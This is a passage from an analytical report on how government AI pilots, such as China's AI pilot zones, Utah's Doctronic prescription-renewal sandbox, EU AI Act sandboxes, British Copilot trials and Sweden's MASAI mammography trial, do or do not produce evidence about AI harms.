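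The university published the results in its own education journal, along with two commentaries. Hu and Wang (2026), of the university's journal centre, write in *Accelerating the Exploration of New Research Paradigms in the Age of Intelligence* that the experiment produced "clear conclusions" and a tremendous public response. Yuan (2026) is more cautious and raises nine questions about matters such as academic norms and teacher-student relations. So the same institution ran the experiment and published both the findings and the commentary, although it did print findings unflattering to AI.

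None of these results comes from a hospital, a care home or a court, where an AI system's mistakes could do more damage than in a writing contest. Researchers studying harm there would count missed diagnoses, falls that a camera failed to detect or judgments overturned on appeal, with and without AI.

### What the pilot-zone studies measure

The AI pilot zones allow a better comparison. Eighteen cities gained this status at different times between 2019 and 2021, so researchers can compare them with cities that did not. In *How Does the Construction of AI Pilot Zones Affect Firms' Green Governance Performance?*, Ren and Wang (2025) used difference-in-differences on 28,004 yearly observations of listed Chinese companies from 2015 to 2023. They compared companies headquartered in pilot-zone cities with companies based elsewhere.

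The outcome was an index of how well a company manages its effect on the environment. A company can get up to six good marks, for things like an environmental certificate, a green award or an emergency plan. It can get up to five bad marks, for things like an official penalty, a pollution accident or excessive emissions. With G good marks and B bad marks, the score is

G × (G − B) / (G + B)² if G is larger than B

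and a similar formula gives a negative score if B is larger. Three good marks and one bad one, for example, give 3 × 2 / 16 = 0.375, which was the median score in the sample.

Ren and Wang estimate that pilot-zone status raised the score by 0.0314 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the company with three good marks and one bad one gains another good mark, its score rises by 0.105 to 0.48. The estimated effect is therefore about the average increase if three in ten such companies each gained one good mark. The standard error is 0.0127, so the true effect could plausibly be between about 0.007 and 0.056.

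The index is rather crude. A company gets a good mark just for having an environmental philosophy, and one good mark with no bad ones gives it the maximum score (1 × 1 / 1 = 1). The index can therefore rise without a factory emitting less.

The study measures the effect of a city's pilot-zone status, which brought much more than AI. These cities set up special funds and research platforms and recruited skilled workers. Hangzhou, for example, paid half the cost of companies' new research equipment. Ren and Wang find that companies in the zones spent more on research, applied for more patents on inventions and had lower costs. Subsidies could explain some of this even at companies that hardly used AI.

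The government did not choose the cities by lottery, as Ren and Wang acknowledge. They found no significant difference in trends between the two groups in the three years before a city became a zone. Allowing provincial capitals and special economic zones to follow separate trends hardly changed the estimate. They also used the number of landline telephones per hundred people in 1984 to predict which cities would become zones, on the assumption that old telephone lines could not affect a company's environmental record today. This gave a larger effect, of 0.052. The assumption is debatable, since places with many telephones in 1984 may have differed in other lasting ways, but the study addresses selection much more seriously than the case studies do.

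The study contains no evidence on whether AI harmed workers, patients or pupils. Researchers could look for such harm with the same method and 18 cities by replacing the environmental index with workplace injuries, unemployment among clerks or successful appeals against benefit decisions. This would still measure the effect of the whole package of policies, so they would also need records of which organisations adopted AI.

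### Favourable places and extra effort

China tested policies locally long before AI. The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann calls this method "experimentation under hierarchy". His *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (2008) argues that a succession of experiments helped leaders overcome powerful interests and ideological objections to reorganising state-owned enterprises after 1978. According to the summary of his model in *Institutionalized trial and error*, local officials try something new because they have a pressing problem or want promotion, often with the backing of a more senior patron. Central leaders then turn the most promising results into "model experiences" for the rest of the country.

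This method is flexible and lets a government make its mistakes on a small scale. Experiments encouraged economic growth where political elites could benefit from new businesses, but they largely failed to provide social goods, which depend on active public supervision and strict enforcement by the central government. Many of the AI bases work on social goods such as education and care for the elderly.

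The centre has also taken more control since Heilmann wrote. Tsai and Lin, in *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"*, describe how a central document now authorises localities to develop policies in the direction the centre wants. According to *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China*, pressure from above has made experimenting an obligation rather than a choice. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, find in millions of policy documents that central control after 2013 reduced local adaptation, often at an economic cost. An official who has to run an experiment, and whose superiors will judge the result, has little reason to publicise a failure.

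The best evidence on how such incentives affect results comes from Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*. They used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 policy experiments that central ministries and commissions began between 1980 and 2020. For each one, they compared income per person in the places that took part with income in the places that did not, in the year before the experiment:

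t = (average income in chosen places − average income elsewhere) / standard error of the difference

A t-statistic far from zero means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The chosen places were richer in 80.7% of the experiments, and 50.5% of the experiments failed a test for representativeness at the 10% level. If officials had drawn the places by lottery, those figures would have been about 50% and 10%. The carbon emissions trading trial that began in 2011, for example, took place in seven of the country's most developed cities and provinces.

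Choosing favourable places contradicts official policy, since the National Development and Reform Commission, which oversees many important experiments, wants places that are fairly representative. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the favourable selection to misaligned incentives between levels of government. Local politicians with good prospects of promotion behaved differently from those near retirement, and ministers' political ties affected which places they chose.

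Local politicians also tried harder than usual during an experiment. Their governments spent almost 5% more on the policy area being tested, especially where the politicians had stronger hopes of promotion. The extra spending did not appear when the policy went national.

Wang and Yang find that central officials did not fully allow for all this when they read the results. When local governments received unexpected income from land sales during an experiment, that income made the policy significantly more likely to become national, even though it was unrelated to the policy's merits. When policies went national, places that resembled the original sites benefited more than others. The version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025 has the same three main findings, on site selection, extra effort and how central officials read the results.

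Their data end in 2020, before the ministries named the 92 AI bases, so they describe the system the bases operate in, not the bases themselves. But the ministries' call for applications in May 2021 made it likely that places with favourable conditions would be selected. According to the Educational Informatization Strategy Research Base, applicants needed high-quality network infrastructure, AI research institutions, leading AI companies and clear local support in money, staff and policy. A poor county with a slow connection and no AI company could hardly qualify, although its residents may be the least able to correct an AI system's mistakes.

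Suppose a care home in one of the bases installs cameras that detect falls. The city wants the experiment to succeed, so it pays for an extra night nurse, who finds the residents the cameras miss. Nobody who falls lies on the floor until morning, and the city reports a success. Homes elsewhere then buy the cameras and cut their night staff to pay for them. The experiment's figures could be accurate and still be a poor guide to what happens in those homes.

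Selecting favourable sites can hide some harms and exaggerate others, so researchers need to publish how they chose their sites. For example, AI might replace more clerks in a rich city full of offices than in a farming county, so a study in the city could overstate job losses for the country as a whole.

### Responsibility when an experiment goes wrong

Yu Ding and Li Zhengfeng distinguish four responsibility gaps that could open if a resident of the care home does lie on the floor all night. A gap in culpability would mean that nobody was enough at fault to deserve blame or punishment. A gap in moral accountability would mean that nobody could explain to the family why the cameras missed the fall. If city officials could not explain it to the public either, there would be a gap in public accountability. The fourth gap is in active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. It opens when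 the supplier, the researchers and the home each assume that somebody else is checking the cameras.

Their remedy is "meaningful human control", an idea also prominent in debates about autonomous weapons. They argue that responsibility has become separated from control, which includes people's understanding of a system, their physical ability to act and their moral involvement. A nurse who watches forty camera feeds at once may be formally in charge, but she could not have prevented the accident, so blaming her would be unfair. To fix this, the experiment's designers would have to give her fewer feeds and train her in what the cameras tend to miss, or make somebody else responsible.

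These gaps also affect how far to trust the results. The home's managers are likely to know about an accident first. If they do not know whether they will have to pay for it, they have a reason to record it as an ordinary fall. Setting clear compensation rules before the experiment would weaken that incentive.

### No harm found and no harm published

The programme's defenders can reply that much of this criticism overlooks what the programme is for. Under the 2020 guidance, the pilot zones are meant to produce experience that other places can copy, and under the call for experimental bases, the bases are meant to produce demonstrations and models by 2025. It is therefore sensible to start in a well-equipped city with keen officials. If a diagnostic assistant fails there, it will probably fail anywhere, and the extra effort may be how people learn to make it work. The bases are also meant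 to discover ethical, safety and legal problems and propose standards in response, so finding harm is part of their official task.

This is a fair defence of pilots as a way to develop workable practice. China also does not adopt everything it tries, as 46.1% of the 633 experiments that Wang and Yang studied did not become national policy. But as with any demonstration project, a pilot's success under good conditions is weak evidence that the practice will be safe under ordinary ones.

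Pilots can also change people's attitudes. Zhu and Wang (2024) compared national surveys from before and after a Chinese pension experiment and found that it had made citizens more willing to accept individual responsibility for their welfare. An AI pilot might similarly get people used to a system. Public acceptance could then rise partly because of the pilot's publicity, whether or not the system was safe.

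If researchers defined a harm beforehand, looked for it among enough people for long enough and did not find it, that is strong evidence of safety. The absence of published harms is much weaker evidence, because perhaps nobody looked, or somebody found a harm and told only the ministry, which the 2025 guidelines allow. Bases in health or elderly care may have careful studies of AI's mistakes that they have not released, but an outsider can't count those as evidence of safety or of danger.

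Published protocols would help to separate these possibilities. A protocol is a plan, written before the experiment, that sets out what the researchers will measure and how they will analyse it. Without one, they can measure many things and report the best. Suppose that an AI system has no effect at all and a city measures 20 unrelated outcomes. Each has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant improvement through luck alone. The chance of at least one such improvement is

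1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

so the city has a good chance of finding something to celebrate. A protocol would reveal that there had been 19 other outcomes, and whether any of them was a harm.

Null results, in which a study detects no difference, matter for a similar reason. If 30 hospitals tested the same diagnostic assistant, misdiagnoses might fall in 14, stay the same in ten and rise in six. If officials then published only the 14 successes as model cases, doctors elsewhere would get a false picture of the assistant, even if each account were true. The ministries already publish favourable selections of this kind. In May 2021 they released a list of "typical cases" from the previous year's AI social experiments, including nine from education, such as an AI course-selection system in the city of Yuncheng.

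Reports of stopped deployments would show whether officials act on bad results. Wang and Yang observe that failed Chinese policy experiments usually stop expanding, and that the government explicitly cancels few of them. The reason could be harm, cost, public opposition or a policy that didn't work, and without an explanation it is impossible to tell which. Governments can publish bad news about their own projects, as the British government did with an unfavourable evaluation of AI. If a Chinese city announced that it had switched off an automated benefits system, and reported how many people the system had wrongly refused, other cities would know what to check before buying it.

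## Regulatory sandboxes as a source of evidence on harm

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under relaxed rules in return for reporting what happens. The company can hardly refuse to answer the regulator's questions, because it needs the permission and can lose it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks and insurers, opened an influential early sandbox in 2016, and several governments now run versions for AI.

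Regulators argue that they learn more from a sandbox than from enforcing or repealing the existing law. Suppose a company has built an AI system that renews prescriptions, in a state where only licensed people may prescribe. Officials learn nothing about the system if the state enforces the law, but if the state repeals the law, the system may reach a million patients before anyone knows how often it makes mistakes. A supervised test exposes a few hundred patients, makes a named company answerable for them, and helps officials see which parts of the law still protect people.

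Utah's Office of AI Policy, which the state legislature created in May 2024, works on this principle. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists its aims as observing and learning, protecting the public and fostering innovation. The office can relax a rule only if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, an agreement can include restitution to users, time to correct violations, and fines. The office's earlier agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers and a tool for diagnosing dental conditions.

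A sandbox can limit harm even if it measures nothing well. Whether it also produces evidence about harm depends on what the company must record, which group officials compare its users with, and how much those officials publish.

### Sandboxes and real-world tests under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets out two kinds of supervised testing in Articles 57 to 61. Each member state must have at least one national AI sandbox, which it may share with other states. Companies can also test certain high-risk systems on the public outside a sandbox.

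The Act treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk. A company with such software can apply to the national authority to enter a sandbox. The authority should answer within three months and normally charges small firms nothing. They then agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the aims, conditions, timetable and methods. Officials help the company identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and check whether its remedies work. If they find a serious risk that nobody can effectively reduce, they can suspend or end the test. Under strict conditions, Article 59 also lets some public-interest projects reuse personal data collected for other purposes.

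At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did, the results and the lessons. The company can use this report to help show that its product complies with the Act, and other authorities must take it "positively into account". This gives the company a good reason to take part, but also a reason to want a favourable report. The public can read the full report only if both the company and the authority agree. The authority must also publish annual reports, or at least abstracts of them, on matters such as incidents and lessons learned.

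The company will not be fined for breaking the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but it remains liable under ordinary law for damage to other people. An applicant who learns that the software wrongly rejected her can therefore still sue.

Article 60 covers tests outside a sandbox. The company sends a plan to the market surveillance authority, and if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the test counts as approved unless national law rules this out. The test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. People must generally give informed consent, and can withdraw without giving a reason. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement if asking for consent would make the test impossible. Article 61 requires the company to tell people beforehand about the test's purpose, its length, any inconvenience and how to ask for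 a decision to be reversed. The company must also report serious incidents and make sure people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

These are good protections, but some of them limit what a test can find. People who consent to having software judge their job applications may differ from those who refuse. If a recruiter reverses every bad rejection within a week, the company can count the rejections but cannot learn how a year of them would affect someone. These articles don't require a comparison group, but a company could create one by having recruiters rank half the applicants without the software.

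The original deadline for the national sandboxes was 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in 2026, moved it to 2 August 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement carried by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The same law delayed the obligations on stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's summary. A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will have four months before those obligations apply, so a six-month test that began that day would finish two months too late to inform them.

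Spain created a pilot sandbox by royal decree in 2023, well before it was required to. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the EU's AI Office may now set up a sandbox too, with priority for smaller firms. If the Office collects the same data in several countries, it could study more users than any one national scheme.

### What the British, Singaporean and Utah schemes measure

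Other governments use the sandbox idea to answer rather different questions.

| Scheme | Who takes part | What it mainly measures | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Live Testing, run by the FCA | Financial firms that are about to use an AI system, or already do | How the system performs, how the firm monitors it and what risks it creates for customers | Names of participants and general lessons |
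| AI Airlock, run by Britain's medicines regulator | Makers of medical AI | Whether a proposed way of showing safety works, such as a method for catching invented statements in a medical summary | Reports on the programme and case studies |
| Global AI Assurance Sandbox, Singapore | Companies using generative AI, paired with specialist testers | Technical faults, such as wrong answers and data leaks | Case studies and advice on testing |
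| AI Learning Laboratory, Utah | Companies whose products existing rules would block or leave in doubt | Whatever the agreement specifies, such as agreement with doctors, complaints and adverse outcomes | Agreements, summaries of results, memoranda and letters |

The Singaporean scheme is closest to a pre-deployment evaluation, even when the application is already in use, because its testers look for faults in the software rather than changes in people's lives. The Airlock is useful because it helps a regulator find a way to check machine-written medical summaries, which it needs before it can say how safe they are. The FCA's scheme comes nearer to studying effects on customers, but even a bank that watches its AI adviser closely may not know what the same customers would have done without it.

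Utah's scheme allows the fullest examination from outside, because the state has published so much about a single product.

### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Doctronic is an American company whose AI system renews prescriptions for people in Utah. A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. The system also checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds nothing wrong, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. It covers about 190 medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It does not renew controlled substances or injections, and it cannot start a new treatment.

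The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed contract despite its title, divides the pilot into three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians check every prescription renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they check every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. The contract dates from October 2025 and lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. The service opened to patients in January 2026.

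Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) and Medical Economics (2026) describe a stricter first phase, in which physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs. The contract's drug list has at least nine groups, from heart drugs to blood thinners, so physicians would review at least 2,250 prescriptions. With only 250 patients in total and 190 medicines, some medicines might never come up before the checks were relaxed.

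The contract names several benchmarks for the first phase, but sets no pass mark for any of them: how many requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how many prescriptions reach the pharmacy. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two can begin. An outsider cannot tell whether 91% agreement would be enough, or 97%, or whether one dangerous renewal would mean failure however good the averages were.

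When the service launched, a state spokesperson told Axios that the AI's recommendations had matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, based on Doctronic's data. The figure probably comes from a study in the company's proposal, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study. Urgent care is also a different task from deciding whether somebody should stay on a heart drug for another three months, so the pilot was needed to find out how well the AI makes that decision.

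Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they are roughly as follows.

| Decision | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal and only a second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither physician agreed | 22 |
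| AI passed the case to a physician, who thought this appropriate | 193 |
| AI passed the case to a physician, who thought this overcautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. A second physician then reviewed the cases where the first had asked for more information. The company's figure of 97% counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it, so the second review could only raise the score. If second physicians had also checked the renewals that the first ones approved, they would probably have objected to some. The state's slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, make a fairer comparison, reporting that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other.

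Even perfect agreement would be limited evidence that the AI's decisions were right, because the physicians judged each case on the information that the AI had gathered. If a patient doesn't know that her kidneys are failing, the AI and the physician may both wrongly approve her blood pressure pills. Jaiswal and colleagues made this point about the AI in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, in a passage quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026): "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." They found nothing in the public documents to show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes.

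The reviewers in the early data were also Doctronic's own physicians. They may have been scrupulous, but their employer had an interest in the result. Doctors may also have a legal reason to side with software. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes an American experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, and 73% did when an AI had spotted the bleed. A doctor who expects juries to think like this might hesitate to overrule an AI.

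The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page on the pilot's progress, says the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found potential weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Because a physician was still approving every prescription, the lack of reported incidents is evidence about the AI and a physician working together, not about the later phases, in which the AI would be allowed to send prescriptions before a physician reviewed them.

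The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained later figures, reported by Nonalgorithmic, for January to September 2026. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. The rest may have gone to a physician, failed an identity check or been abandoned, and officials would learn something different about the product from each outcome. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, there were safety concerns and both reviewers disagreed with the AI. If those 13 came from roughly 600 renewals, the rate is about 2%. At that rate, a system that renewed 100,000 prescriptions by itself would approve around 2,000 that two doctors would have stopped. It is unclear how many of those would injure anyone.

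Doctronic can also change the system in response to the results. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medicines after physicians called many of its referrals overcautious. This is a reasonable use of a pilot, since a needless referral can leave a patient without medication. But a less cautious system will probably also approve more renewals that it should have referred, so the earlier agreement rate would no longer apply and physicians would have to measure it again.

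### How doctors and officials changed the pilot

Utah's medical licensing board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, had no part in approving the pilot. The company's proposal had promised to share results with the board, but the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it heard of the agreement only afterwards. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) reported for the Associated Press that, according to the board's chair, members found out from the news. Perrone also reported that five AI specialists oversaw the pilot and none was a doctor. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot.

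Officials refused, pointing out that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. They invited the board to examine the data and later set up a joint working group with the board.

Two weeks after the refusal, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, and would need regular physician visits and up-to-date laboratory results. The office also wanted Doctronic to encourage patients to share their medical records, though patients could decline.

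These proposals followed public objections to particular drugs by members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. The pilot's data did not prompt the proposals. The board members could have made the same objections from the drug list before any patient used the service, although the pilot helped indirectly because publicity led more experts to read the list. The memorandum also describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but then proposes laboratory tests for several drugs on it.

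The memorandum is right that ordinary renewals are far from perfect, which counts in the pilot's favour. A busy clinician often approves a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient's recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can sometimes supply an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. Patients who run out of medicine can also come to harm. If the real alternative to Doctronic is a hurried doctor or no pills, it would be unfair to compare it with a careful doctor who has the full record open. But the office admits that its comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist may know the patient, and a patient's recent history is most useful in long-term illness.

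Responsibility was also unclear. The contract preserves patients' legal remedies, but the company's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office asked the company to remove the malpractice clause and lift the cap for these renewals. This conflict weakens the regulators' claim that a sandbox makes somebody accountable from the start, although supervision did reveal the problem.

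In November 2026 the office and a state legislator published a draft law on medical AI. As Nonalgorithmic explains, the draft defines meaningful review as a licensed clinician judging each output for the particular patient before she receives it. Reviewing only a sample, reviewing afterwards, or reviewing with too many cases or too little time would not count. By this definition the pilot's second and third phases involve no meaningful review, so a system used this way could operate only under a sandbox agreement. No agreement could waive malpractice liability, and whoever controls the system could be sued as a health care provider.

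Utah approved three more pilots in October (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*), before the first pilot's final results were available. The new pilots could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, lists acne care and physical therapy after childbirth among the new uses.

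### Capital raised and speed to market

Economists have evaluated sandboxes mainly by what happens to the companies in them. Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues (2024) studied the FCA's original sandbox for financial technology in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*. Firms that entered it went on to raise more capital than firms that did not. Cornelli and colleagues argue that admission gave investors information about a young company's quality and reduced their uncertainty about how the regulator would treat it.

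This finding is useful to a government that wants more start-ups, but it provides no evidence that the firms' customers were any safer. An investor wants to know whether a lending app will survive and grow, and an app that pushes people into unaffordable debt might do both for years. How quickly a firm reaches the market is not evidence of safety either, because faster approval is a benefit if the product is good but brings a bad product to more people sooner.

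More funding could even increase the harm from a mistake, since the company can afford to expand before anybody notices the problem. To learn about safety, an evaluator would need to follow the customers. For a lending app, the evaluator would compare missed payments, upheld complaints and written-off debts with those of similar borrowers who used another lender. For Doctronic, the evaluator would track hospital visits, serious side effects and days without medicine.

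After three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged that it had no robust evidence on benefits, because it had put basic safety measures first. It had only anecdotes about convenience, such as help in several languages and service at any hour, and planned to look at some of the benefits later. Putting safety first is sensible for protecting patients, but it means the pilot could spend much of its first year without showing whether anybody takes their medicine more reliably.

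### Who takes part, and compared with whom

Companies choose whether to apply to a sandbox, and they can also choose the regulator. Oskowitz said Doctronic picked Utah partly because its officials were friendly to technology. Firms with weak products or something to hide will tend to stay away, so a good record among participants is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Utah can fairly ignore this selection bias when it decides about Doctronic alone, but not when it writes a law for every company that follows.

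Patients also select themselves, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concedes that this "unknown self-selection bias" prevents a confident estimate of safety. The bias could make a chatbot look safer or riskier than it would be for the average patient. People who are comfortable with a chatbot may be younger and healthier than average. But the office also cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and those who turn to a chatbot for that reason may have gone years without a blood test.

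Regulators deliberately keep the number of users small to limit how many people a bad product can hurt. This also limits what officials can learn. 250 renewals without an accident would provide little evidence about rare injuries, and splitting them among nine groups of drugs leaves even fewer for the dangerous ones. Regulators answer that they expand in stages and keep checking. This works better for common mistakes than for rare ones, especially if the checks shrink to 5–10% of cases just as the number of patients grows.

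The lack of a comparison group is the easiest gap to close. Utah's contract calls for comparing the AI's decisions with physicians' opinions of them, but not for comparing the AI's patients with other patients. Officials could mix 300 of the AI's renewals with 300 from ordinary clinics, remove the labels, and ask independent doctors which ones they would have stopped. That would test the office's argument that ordinary renewals are no better than the AI's. The doctors would need each patient's full record, including whatever the AI didn't see, so that they could catch mistakes caused by missing information.

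A randomised trial would also be practical. Doctronic already offers a free video visit with a doctor to patients whose requests the AI turns down. The state could randomly assign half of the patients who agree to take part to the AI's decision and half to a video visit, then compare side effects and missed doses over a year. Both groups would have chosen to use Doctronic, so self-selection would not distort the comparison, although the result might not hold for people who would never use a chatbot.

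Critics have also asked whether an office that exists partly to foster innovation can judge innovators fairly. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot in a press release titled *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, in which its director praised the balance between innovation and consumer safety. The word "partnership" fits poorly with the contract, under which the state does not endorse the product and Doctronic may not mention the agreement in advertising without permission. After this announcement, stopping the pilot would embarrass the state as well as the company. Chinese officials who run experiments for their superiors face similar pressure.

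Utah's regulators reply that they have no financial interest in any company and want only to find the best policy. They can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. They have published criticism of their own pilot, including the medical board's letter, which many agencies would not do. One office can both promote and supervise if someone outside it checks the results. The state has begun an independent review of the Doctronic data, but Nonalgorithmic reports that the review relies on ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor.

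## Randomised trials in clinics, courts, schools and government offices

Utah's officials could not tell how Doctronic's patients would have fared without it, because those patients had chosen a chatbot and other people had not. Statistical adjustment can remove measured differences between the two groups, such as age, but not unmeasured ones, such as patience with software. Assigning people by lottery balances both kinds, on average. Jim Greiner of Harvard Law School argues in Harvard Law Today's *Transforming law into a science* that judges and lawyers should trust randomised trials over anecdote and personal experience, as doctors came to do in the twentieth century.

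### The British government's Copilot trials

The British government, for example, did not allocate licences by lottery in its trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. From October to December 2024, 20,000 government employees in 12 organisations had licences. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, which would come to 13 working days a year, and 82% said they would not want to go back to working without it.

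The estimated saving of 26 minutes comes from a survey. Staff picked a range, from less than five minutes to more than an hour, and analysts used the middle of each range except the highest, which they counted as 60 minutes. Nobody timed the work, and no group without Copilot answered the same questions. The 7,115 respondents were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. Only 2% of them had never used it, whereas usage records show that about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. In the extreme case that everybody who did not respond saved nothing, which the survey can't rule out, the average for all 20,000 would be about 9 minutes.

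One of the 12 organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, examined its own 1,000 licences more closely. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) reports that 72% of the 300 people whose diaries the analysts used were satisfied with Copilot and fewer than 1% were dissatisfied. But the department found no robust evidence that the time they saved made them more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. The evaluation may have missed a gain, because measuring productivity was not a key aim and the department collected little data on it.

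The department also watched eleven people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without it. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot marked the results out of five.

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
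| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people are far too few to support a firm conclusion, and some may have been better at Excel. Still, the last row is worrying, because in the diaries staff credited Copilot with saving more than half an hour on each data analysis, and people who don't know that an analysis is wrong will report being satisfied with it.

The department came close to running a randomised trial. It gave about 70% of the licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff, so that the users would be more representative. It could have drawn a second random group, given them no licences, and measured the same work in both random groups.

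The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) does have a comparison group. Its analysts surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 staff without licences, adjusted for factors including job, grade and keenness on AI, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. This is better evidence than the 26-minute figure, but it still relies on self-reports. The department acknowledges that licences went to whoever came first, often through a manager or a colleague's nomination, so users may have been more motivated or better with technology in ways that the adjustment missed. Nobody surveyed either group before the trial began.

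Interviews can reveal effects that a trial's averages would hide. One official with a hearing disability told the Department for Business and Trade that Copilot's record of meetings let them relax a little instead of concentrating on every word. But all three evaluations were about staff, so they can't show whether the public got answers faster or got more wrong answers.

### Breast screening in Sweden

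Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, and two radiologists normally read each one. Breast radiologists are scarce, so a system that let one of them do the work of two would be useful if it didn't miss cancers. Researchers led from Lund University tested such a system in the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), with money from the Swedish Cancer Society, regional cancer centres and the government.

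Between April 2021 and December 2022, a trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

A cancer that a radiologist misses may appear months later as an interval cancer, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. These cancers tend to be aggressive. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) therefore made the rate of interval cancers their main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and waited two years after screening to measure it. The table also includes the number of cancers found at screening, taken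 from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

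MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not much worse than the old one. The researchers decided beforehand to tolerate a rise of up to 20% in interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. An 18% rise would be within the limit and would mean about three more interval cancers for every 10,000 women.

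The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reads "Fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. That is true of the women in the trial, but if the AI made no difference, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about 41% of the time. The trial gives good evidence that the AI does not make interval cancers much more common, but weak evidence that it makes them rarer.

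The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it needs some care too:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

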